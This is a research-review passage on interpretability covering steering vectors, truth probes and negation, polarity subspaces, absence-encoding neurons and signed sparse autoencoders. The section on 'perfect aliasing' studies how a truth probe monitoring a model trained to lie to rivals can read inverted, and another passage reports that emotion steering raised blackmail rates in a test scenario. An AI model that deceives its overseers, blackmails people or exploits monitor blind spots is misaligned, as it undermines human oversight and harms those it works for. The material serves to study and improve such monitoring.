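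At high intensities (*α* of 1.3 or more), subtracting the parent's vector raised the projection score by 28 to 209 standard deviations instead of lowering it, and the model wrote stray punctuation. A projection onto the steering vector is therefore poor evidence that steering has changed what the text is about.

### Reading a concept and writing its name

Gangloff explains the weak steering by distinguishing two vectors. The concept vector is a reading vector. The writing vector is the direction that, when added to the activations, most strongly raises the model's score for the concept's name. To find it, Gangloff used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final activations, on average over ordinary texts. If the matrix *J* describes this average effect, the writing vector points along

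*J*ᵀ(*g* ⊙ *w*)

Here *w* is the unembedding vector of the name, *g* is a list of fixed weights from the model's final normalisation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a name with several tokens, Gangloff used the first token, which is an approximation.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average of such matrices may not behave like any of them. They show that the lens favours directions whose effects stay similar across contexts. It could therefore fail for a technical term that fits only a few contexts. But when Gangloff tested the writing vectors directly, adding one typically raised the probability of the concept's name more than that of any other token.

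For comparison, Gangloff built concept vectors for 48 emotions from stories that never name the emotion. The table shows each group's average cosine similarity between the concept vector and the writing vector. It also shows where the concept's name ranks among all tokens, sorted by how much adding the concept vector raises their probability.

| Concepts | Cosine, 7B | Cosine, 32B | Median rank of name, 7B | Median rank of name, 32B |
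|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.06 | 0.09 | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concepts with everyday names, such as "ring" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical concepts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

A cosine of 0.01–0.02 means that adding the concept vector moves the activation only 1–2% as far along the writing vector as adding the writing vector itself. To promote the name equally, the concept vector would need 50 to 100 times the intensity, far beyond the point where the text becomes incoherent. For emotions, the factor is 11 to 18. Emotion vectors are also almost perpendicular to their writing vectors, at about 85 to 87 degrees, so mathematical and emotion concepts differ only in extent. The difference still matters in practice, since across 48 mathematical concepts a larger cosine went with a better rank for the name, with correlations of −0.75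 and −0.85 in the two models.

Gangloff suggests that emotions affect the tone of a text and so many of its words, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word that has little to do with the concept. This is plausible but untested. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides independent evidence that emotion vectors promote related words. In Gemma 2 27B, the vector for "proud" most strongly promoted "proud", "proudly" and "beaming", although the top word for "loving" was "goofy". Some of the structure of the emotion vectors comes from vocabulary, as in mathematics. Their main axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the correlation was already 0.48 in the model's fixed word vectors.

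Other experiments provide evidence that emotion vectors steer well. In the original study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering at an intensity of 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72%. At that intensity, the mathematical vectors did not change even the projection score. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found that stronger steering produced more emotional text in three open models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clear shift in tone, though steering towards anger severely reduced coherence. These studies used different models and measures, and Gangloff did not repeat the full steering experiment with emotions, so the size of the gap between emotion and mathematical vectors is uncertain.

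Even successful steering with an emotion vector would not show that the vector distinguishes topic from state, because a text about anger is usually also an angry text. In mathematics, topic and state differ whenever a text discusses a property that its object lacks, such as commutativity in the case of S₃.

The gap between reading and writing is not unique to mathematics. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that differences of averages were among the best detectors of 500 varied concepts but steered less well than simply prompting the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, given by

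*w* ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ₊* − *μ₋*)

where *Σ* describes how activations vary within each class and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction that corrects for this variation, and a very large one gives the plain difference of averages. In the earlier example of a concept along (1, 0) and a brightness that affects both entries, the formula gives (5, −4) for *λ* = 0 and (9, −4) for *λ* = 4, and approaches (1, 0) as *λ* grows. In all three models tested, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. Gangloff's concept vectors are already differences of averages, so replacing a classifier's direction with an average would not fix their weak steering.

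A small cosine does not always mean that steering will fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied whether Gemma 2 2B recognises invented places such as Norlandia. A probe separated real from invented names perfectly, but the detecting direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that makes the model decline to answer. Across the behaviours they tested, however, such cosines did not predict which ones they could steer. Gangloff's cosines predict only how strongly a vector promotes one particular word.

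Writing vectors, in turn, work poorly for reading. Within a single solution by R1-Qwen-7B, the writing vector for a concept predicted the concept's name 64 tokens in advance with an AUC of only 0.59. Removing the vector while the model wrote the next tokens made the name 33 to 41 percentage points less likely to appear. The model still expressed the idea in other words, so the vector controlled the name much more than the concept.

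## True or false, asserted or denied: when a probe's sign flips

Negating a sentence reverses its truth value, so pairs like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", which differ only in the negation, are a natural test for a truth probe. Probes that separate true from false affirmative sentences almost perfectly can rank negated sentences backwards, scoring false ones above true ones. The probe for mathematical membership avoided this error, probably because its training statements included denials.

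### Four sentences about Paris

We can give each sentence three labels. Truth, *τ*, is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. Polarity, *p*, is +1 if the sentence affirms a claim and −1 if it denies one. The third label is +1 if the unnegated claim, which is the sentence with any "not" removed, is true and −1 if it is false.

| Sentence | Truth (*τ*) | Polarity (*p*) | Unnegated claim (*τp*) |
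|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

For the two affirmative sentences, labeling by whether the sentence is true gives the same labels as labeling by whether the city is in the country. A probe trained only on such sentences could therefore learn either property. For the negated sentences, the two sets of labels are opposite, so a probe that had learned which cities are in which countries would score the false sentence "Paris is not in France" above the true sentence "Paris is not in Japan". Its AUC for truth on negated sentences would be close to 0.

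Truth is also the product of the other two labels, so a linear probe cannot compute it from them, just as it could not compute the colours of Othello discs. If a linear probe correctly classifies both affirmative and negated statements as true or false, the network has probably already combined the claim with the "not".

### The general and the polarity-dependent direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation *h* for such a sentence as

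*h* = *μ_p* + *τ t_G* + *τp t_P*

Here *μ_p* is the average activation for sentences of polarity *p*, *t_G* is the general truth direction and *t_P* is the polarity-dependent one. Papers sometimes call *t_P* the polarity direction, which is misleading because a sentence's position along it depends on *τp*, the truth of the unnegated claim. The difference between affirmative and negated sentences is in *μ_p*.

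Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, estimates the directions from averages over the four kinds of sentence:

- affirmative: *t_A* = mean(true affirmative) − mean(false affirmative)
- negated: *t_N* = mean(true negated) − mean(false negated)
- general: *t_G* ∝ *t_A* + *t_N*
- polarity-dependent: *t_P* ∝ *t_A* − *t_N*

Substituting the model of *h* gives *t_A* = 2(*t_G* + *t_P*) and *t_N* = 2(*t_G* − *t_P*). A difference of averages over affirmative sentences therefore mixes *t_G* and *t_P*, and its behaviour on negated sentences depends on which of them is longer. The table shows scores along *t_G* + *t_P* when *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular. It leaves out *μ_p*, which adds the same amount to the scores of both negated sentences.

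| Sentence | *t_G* has length 1, *t_P* length 2 | Both have length 1 | *t_G* has length 2, *t_P* length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +5 | +2 | +5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | −3 | 0 | +3 |

The probe ranks the affirmative sentences correctly in all three cases. It ranks the negated sentences backwards when *t_P* is longer, cannot separate them when the lengths are equal, and ranks them correctly when *t_G* is longer. The cosine similarity between *t_A* and *t_N* is −0.6, 0 and 0.6, respectively.

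Pooling affirmative and negated sentences can hide the reversal. With the scores in the first column, a true sentence outscores a false one in three of the four comparisons, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. This makes the probe look mediocre at detecting truth, although its AUC is 1 on affirmative sentences and 0 on negated ones.

### From opposite to aligned

The problem appeared soon after the first truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's activations, but Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not", as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recounts.

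Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from Llama 2 models for simple statements, including "The city of [city] is in [country]" and its negation. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally lined up (see the table above). Larger model size had a similar effect on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, whose truth directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model and aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one.

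They suggested that a model may represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, as well as truth. Truth probes might also be detecting how probable the text is. In the largest model, true statements about cities tended to be more probable than false ones when affirmative (a correlation of 0.85) and less probable when negated (−0.63). But probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

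Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes more accurate on other datasets, mostly because they handled other negated statements better. It also made the city direction better at changing the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers moved towards those for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages moved the answers 77% of the way when computed from affirmative sentences alone and 85% when computed from affirmative and negated sentences together.

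This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. The Spanish test statements were all affirmative, so a direction representing whether a word matches its translation could have had the same effect. A direction computed from probable and improbable text, without truth labels, moved the answers 70% of the way.

Bürger and colleagues then explained the failure under negation with the two directions *t_G* and *t_P*, which they separated by adding negated statements to the training data. *Social Priors* (2026) applied their method to Qwen3-32B, and *t_G* reached an AUC of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately. The same fixed direction had a median AUC of 0.96 on new statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, but at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the median detection rate was only 50%.

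### Finding all three labels from the pairing

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recovered separate directions for a sentence's truth, its polarity and the truth of its unnegated claim, without using labels for which sentences were true. They wrote all four versions of the sentence for each city and added up the four activations. Each label is +1 for two versions and −1 for the other two, so its contribution cancels in the sum, while anything the versions share, such as the city, adds up.

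The method therefore looks for directions along which the sums vary much less than the original activations. These are eigenvectors of the difference between two matrices, one describing how the sums vary and the other how the activations vary. In Llama 2 7B, the top eigenvector separated true sentences from false ones, the second separated sentences by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third separated them by polarity.

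The three directions Schouten and Bloem describe are orthogonal because the method guarantees it. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular. The informative result is that each direction clearly matched one of the labels. This suggests that the model has computed the truth of the whole sentence and still keeps the parts it could have used to compute it.

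A researcher still needs labels to identify what each direction represents. On a dataset about plausible causes and effects, the top direction seemed to separate pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the next direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Without inspecting examples, a researcher could easily have mistaken the top direction for a truth probe.

### The layer decides which direction dominates

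*Truth is Universal* analysed a single layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two-direction picture describes a transition across layers. Probes fitted to affirmative city sentences were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. They generalised well to negated sentences only from the middle layers onwards.

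The relative strength of the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, *t_P* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t_G* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, *t_G* dominated and *t_P* had faded. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with a near-perfect AUC on affirmative sentences would therefore get a probe that tracks whether the unnegated claim is true.

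Even in later layers, a truth direction fitted to some statements can work poorly on others. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. At layer 25, a probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted to lists of five reached 0.82 on them. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. For simple facts, the probe directions with and without this question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers.

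Vicidomini found the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One part of the study used 45 pairs of affirmative sentences about familiar facts, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted the activations within each pair and took the direction along which the differences were largest. This direction alone had an AUC of 0.938 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.989 for an ordinary linear probe on the full activations.

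Vicidomini interprets the gap as evidence that truth is represented in more than one dimension. That is possible, but a linear probe also scores sentences along a single direction. The gap may only show that the direction of the largest difference is not the one that best separates the sentences, as with concept activation vectors.

The gap also depended on which token the activations came from. Vicidomini took them at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. When the sentences had no full stop, the last token was the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", so part of the apparent truth signal was the identity of the word. The average gap across six models shrank from 0.094 with the full stop to 0.016 without it.

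Because both sentences in each pair are affirmative, the 0.938 cannot show whether the axis reads truth or the unnegated claim. A separate experiment with all four kinds of sentence tested this:

| Direction | Test sentences | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative (*t_A*) | affirmative | 0.981 |
| Affirmative (*t_A*) | negated | 0.079 |
| General (*t_G*) | negated | 0.954 |

The cosine similarity between *t_A* and *t_N* was −0.415. If *t_G* and *t_P* are perpendicular, the squared length of *t_P* was about 2.4 times that of *t_G*. Vicidomini chose the layer by its performance on affirmative sentences, and the reversal might be weaker at a later layer. Still, the general direction did well at the same layer, so the model's activations there contained the information that the affirmative probe missed.

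### Does the model use polarity?

To find out whether models use polarity, researchers have changed it inside the model and checked whether the output changes accordingly.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, did this by steering models while they translated sentences. The steering direction was the difference between the models' average activations on negated sentences and on otherwise identical affirmative ones. In the three models where it transferred best, adding the direction computed from English sentences introduced a negation in 93–100% of translations from Vietnamese, French and Chinese, and subtracting it removed one from 88–99%. Random directions typically had no effect.

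The direction controls more than the word "not". In 44 cases where a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling" or "rarely", subtracting the direction reversed the meaning 68% of the time. This is strong evidence that models use polarity, but little evidence about truth, because a model can translate a denial correctly without representing whether it is true.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that requires comparing polarities. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", a model has to decide whether "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If the two sentences describe the same event, the answer is "true" when the product of their polarities is +1 and "false" when it is −1. If they describe different events, the answer is "cannot be determined".

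Doan and colleagues trained a 64-dimensional subspace to carry the polarity of one sentence in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They then replaced the activation's component in this subspace with the one from a prompt about a different event. When the two polarities matched, the models were still right in 87.9–97.5% of cases, but a swap that did nothing would also pass this test. The more informative test used differing polarities, where the models kept their original answer in only 1.8–10.7% of cases and gave the predicted new one in 76.6–94.9%. The subspace therefore carries a polarity that is not tied to a particular event.

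A second subspace, for whether the two polarities agree, also worked when the negation was "failed to", although the researchers had trained it only on "did not". It was less reliable when the replacement came from a prompt whose sentences described different events. When the polarities agreed in both prompts or disagreed in both, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did in at most 13.5% of cases. The subspace may carry the verdict "true" or "false" more than a general comparison of polarities.

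A model can also process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six small open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer for 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the affirmative ones. Adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right answer in 95–98% of cases, but often not far enough for the model to prefer it.

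Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". With the best layer chosen for each model, blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. They also found that the models mostly build a new representation for the negated phrase, such as one that promotes "solid" for "not gas". To a lesser extent, the models suppress the original concept. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that attention heads supporting the original answer attend less to its tokens once the prompt contains a negation.

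### Perfect aliasing

The same ambiguity as in affirmative sentences can arise wherever two labels agree on all the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this agreement "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can mislead someone using a truth probe to monitor a deceptive model.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the letter.

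With allies, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to these trials could follow either, just as a probe fitted to affirmative sentences could follow truth or the unnegated claim. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Any comparison that the probe gets right for one label it gets wrong for the other, so

AUC(secret bit) + AUC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials. That is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, which would be impossible if the bit had disappeared from the model's activations. The low AUC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. We would also expect this reversal if the probe follows the prescribed answer.

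Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will track. Two other reward-trained models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, yet their ally-fitted probes still read the bit fairly well, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B under one wording of the instruction to deceive, one fitted under that wording and the other under a different wording. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, so good performance on honest behaviour could not show which probe to trust.

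The inverted probes in the main game had read the bit correctly in earlier layers, whereas city probes on negated sentences are inverted in early layers and correct in later ones. The main-game probes plausibly flip because the last layers prepare the model's output, which for a rival is the false answer. A late layer is therefore not a safe choice in general.

### Mixed training and what "never gone" means

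To fix this, Jayabahu proposes fitting the probe to ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label in both. The prescribed answer then differs from the label on half of the trials, so the probe cannot succeed by tracking that answer. The mixed probe had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival trials where the ally-fitted probe had 0.006. In four of the reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.59 at the final layer, so the mixed probe was not simply the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed.

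The mixed probe also had around 700 training examples instead of 350, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains earlier reports of truth probes scoring below chance on deceptive models. The result shows that such a score alone is not evidence that a model no longer represents the truth.

The "truth" in the paper's title is the secret bit, and "never gone" means that a linear probe could still recover the bit at the position where the model answers. It does not mean that the model believed or used the bit's value. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input.

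To test this, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with one the model had to work out by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect in later layers. By comparison, it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests that the probe can also read a computed value. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version, so the full result remains untested for facts a model has to infer.

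Steering gave little evidence that the model used the direction found by the mixed probe. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. In a Gemma model that was only instructed to lie, Jayabahu varied the steering strength and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. That share ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted one. The mixed direction therefore had less effect on the answers, even though its probe detected the truth more accurately. However, adding the same vector on every trial may just favour the answer "1".

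Mixed training can be hard to use as a remedy for a monitor because it requires examples in which the model deceives and the developer knows the truth. A developer may have no such examples for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

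## Neurons and sparse features: opposites and absences

Researchers train a truth probe from labels, but they usually study neurons and SAE features by picking one and naming it after what its most activating inputs have in common. This can miss a value in two ways. The neuron or feature may be responding to the absence of something from those inputs, or its activation may be unable to go below zero, so it cannot represent an opposite.

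### A neuron for "A and not B"

*What is Missing?* defines an encoded absence for image classifiers. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input *x* lowers the neuron's activation *z*:

*z*(*x* with the concept) < *z*(*x* without the concept)

Adding a dog to a picture without changing anything else has to reduce the neuron's activation. A neuron doesn't qualify just because it is inactive in pictures of dogs.

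A neuron with two inputs is enough to do this. Let *A* and *B* be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the neuron compute

*z* = max(0, *A* − *B*)

The positive weight lets *A* activate the neuron, and the negative weight lets *B* reduce that activation. The outer function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| *A* | *B* | *A* − *B* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
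| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only for "A and not B". But a researcher who collects the pictures with the highest activations will see only the first row. All the pictures contain A, so "A" seems the right name. None contains B, but they also lack thousands of other things, so the researcher can't tell from them that the absence of B matters.

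Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to an output, have the same limitation on these pictures because they can score only what is there. Looking at the lowest activations after the ReLU doesn't help either, because the ReLU gives 0 both for pictures with only B and for pictures with neither concept. Only the third column shows the difference.

### "Closed", "not open" and "no door"

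Suppose that earlier neurons detect doors, fully open doors and fully closed doors, each with an output of 1 or 0. We can build three neurons from them that are easy to confuse:

- "closed" computes max(0, closed)
- "a door that is not open" computes max(0, door − open)
- "no open door" computes max(0, 1 − open), where the 1 is a constant

| Picture | "Closed" | "A door that is not open" | "No open door" |
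|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-open door | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No door | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Opening a closed door lowers all three activations, so in that context all three neurons encode the absence of "open". A minimal pair of an open and a closed door can't distinguish them. The half-open door separates the first neuron from the second, and the picture without a door separates the third from the other two. Only the first neuron identifies the value "closed". A researcher who finds that open doors inhibit a neuron still needs these two extra pictures to know what its activation means.

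### Looking for what lowers an activation

*What is Missing?* proposes two changes to standard methods. The first is to calculate attributions for a class on pictures of other classes. If a classifier relies on the absence of a spaniel's snout to recognise Irish setters, the snout should receive a negative attribution for "Irish setter" in a picture of a spaniel. The second is to search for inputs that minimise a neuron's pre-ReLU activation, as well as inputs that maximise it.

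The researchers first tried both modified methods on a small network modelled on motion detection in fruit flies. Some of a fly's neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. This helps the fly tell a moving scene from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once. In the network, one output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, and another averages the two. For the first output, standard attributions and the most activating patches showed only rightward motion. The modified methods also showed that leftward motion inhibits it.

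The researchers set the weights of this network by hand, so it shows only that the methods can find an absence the researchers already knew was there. In a second experiment, a small network learned to tell whether a picture contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. Like the "A and not B" neuron, its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green. Standard methods highlighted the red and blue pixels, although the right answer doesn't depend on them.

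For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the researchers found the 100 pictures that most activated each channel of the last layer before the classifier, then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each picture. The table shows the average activation for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
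|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Inhibition is common in these networks. But the researchers chose each patch because it had one of the lowest activations for that channel, and they counted any family of patterns with a shared effect as a concept. The figures therefore don't show that nearly every channel encodes the absence of something a person could name. In the examples they inspected, a channel that supported one class was often inhibited by features of a related class, as with Border collies and Leonbergers. They picked the patches for these examples by hand, and the full sets of patches contained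 several different concepts.

The same test casts doubt on some earlier descriptions of neurons. Mu and Andreas's method describes a neuron with a logical formula, which may include NOT. In VGG19, pasting in patches of the concept that follows NOT gave an activation of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches. In these formulas, NOT means that the neuron's active regions do not overlap with the concept, which can be true even if the concept has no effect on the neuron.

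Inhibition also affects the final answer. The researchers pasted eight of the least activating patches for the most important channel into pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any neuron's activation, the least activating patches changed the answer in 8.2% of cases and random patches in 3.5%. Most of the original effect therefore depended on the activation the patches added.

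### A shortcut based on absence

Overlooking an absence can leave a bias in place. The researchers trained a classifier on skin photographs in which every benign lesion appeared next to a coloured patch and no malignant lesion did. A known remedy penalises the network during training if its "benign" score depends on the patch. But the network can still use the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", so the researchers also penalised the patch's effect on the "malignant" score.

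The table shows the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly.

| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | All pictures without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99 | 0 | 51 |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 88 | 17 | 77 |
| Penalty on both scores | 88 | 43 | 81 |

A network trained on photographs without any patches also scored 81% in the last column, and the researchers conclude that their method removed the bias. The other columns suggest that the method removed only part of it. Adding a patch to a malignant lesion still reduced accuracy from 88% to 43%, although the patch provides no medical information.

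### One axis, two features

An absence can be hard to find because the researcher looks only at high activations. With most SAEs, the restriction is built into the method. The decoder rebuilds an activation as

*x̂* = *b* + *z₁d₁* + … + *zₘdₘ*

where *b* is a constant vector called the bias, each *dᵢ* is a feature's direction, and no strength *zᵢ* can be negative.

Suppose that a network represents "male" as *αd* and "female" as −*αd*, where *d* has length 1 and *α* is positive, and that the bias is zero. A feature with direction *d* can rebuild "male" exactly by using the strength *α*. For "female", its squared error is

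|−*αd* − *zd*|² = (*α* + *z*)²

Because *z* cannot be negative, the best choice is *z* = 0, which leaves an error of *α*², the same as if the feature were missing. To reconstruct both values, the SAE needs a second feature with direction −*d*.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this splits a single concept into redundant parts. They derive the common types of SAE from a general problem, which is to find strengths that are close to the encoder's raw scores *u* but mostly zero. For a single score, this can mean minimising

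½(*z* − *u*)² + *λ*|*z*| with *z* ≥ 0

The solution is max(*u* − *λ*, 0), a ReLU with a threshold. JumpReLU, another common activation function, keeps scores above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets any negative ones to zero. In all three, the condition *z* ≥ 0 rules out negative strengths, though the strengths can be sparse without it.

Zhu and colleagues therefore drop the condition and keep the *k* scores with the largest absolute values. They call this method AbsTopK. If the raw scores are (2, −3, 1, −0.5) and *k* = 2, the two methods give:

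- TopK: (2, 0, 1, 0)
- AbsTopK: (2, −3, 0, 0)

TopK discards the largest score of all because it is negative.

### How well AbsTopK works

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers of each of four language models, the largest being Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The table summarises six further tests. The second column counts the layers, out of eight, on which AbsTopK alone scored best. The other columns show scores for layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, and higher scores are better.

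| Test | AbsTopK best, out of 8 | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier | 8 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Disrupting the detection of one class but not others | 8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Changing one fact about a thing but not others | 6 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Removing dangerous biological knowledge | 6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
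| Keeping general features separate from specific ones | 6 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Classifying texts from a few features | 6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Zhu and colleagues write that AbsTopK outperforms the other methods across all the tests, but it came last in some individual comparisons, including the final row. Its advantage is most consistent on the first two tests, and the first is especially relevant to opposites. In one version of that test, a classifier learns to identify professions from biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The experimenter then switches off a few SAE features to remove the influence of gender. If a single signed feature covers both genders, switching it off removes both, whereas an ordinary SAE would need two features switched off. This may explain part of the advantage, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

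Zhu and colleagues also used a feature to make models safer on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, this raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. The difference of averages, which requires labelled examples, reached 80.6. In the other three settings, the difference of averages scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher than AbsTopK. Allowing negative strengths therefore lets an unsupervised method perform about as well as a simple supervised one on this task.

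### When two features are the best code

A pair of opposite features can be the optimal code. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out the best possible code when feature strengths cannot be negative and the SAE's penalty is proportional to their sum. In the simplest case, the data vary along a single line, so one variable *x* describes each text. Dorrell finds that the best code then uses one feature if *x* is inactive in more than half of the texts, and otherwise two features pointing in opposite directions.

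The reason is easiest to see when the penalty is small and the SAE has to rebuild *x* almost exactly. A text's total strength is then its distance from the bias *b*, and the average distance is smallest when *b* is the median of the data. If more than half of the texts share the lowest value, that value is the median, and all the other texts lie on one side of it, so one feature can reach them all. If texts lie on both sides of the median, the SAE needs a feature for each side.

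"Inactive" here means that the variable is at its lowest value, which is not the same as neutral. The distinction matters for opposites, as we can see by working out three cases:

| Values of *x* | Best bias | Features | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 90% of texts, +1 in 10% | 0 | one | 0.1 |
| −1 in 10%, 0 in 80%, +1 in 10% | 0 | two, opposite | 0.2 |
| −1 in 70%, +1 in 30% | −1 | one | 0.6 |

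The first row could be a topic that most texts don't mention. The second could be gender or sentiment, for which most texts are neutral. The neutral value lies between the other two, so the attribute gets a pair of features however rarely it is relevant. An SAE with signed strengths would reconstruct the same texts with one feature and the same average strength of 0.2. The pair therefore adds one dictionary entry but doesn't make the code less sparse.

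In the third row, every text has one of two values, as if every text described a door as either open or closed. The SAE puts the more common value, say "closed", into the bias and gives a feature only to "open". A researcher looking for a "closed" feature wouldn't find one, although the strength of the "open" feature would distinguish the two values perfectly.

This theory fits an observation that Dorrell takes from Sun and colleagues (2025). SAEs trained on the model Gemma 2 contained features that were active on 10–50% of inputs and came in opposite pairs. A bias at the median would explain the upper limit, because at most half of the data can lie on either side. The pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues used an activation function that allows negative strengths. This suggests that the model represented each pair as a single axis, which the SAE split in two because it couldn't use negative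 strengths.

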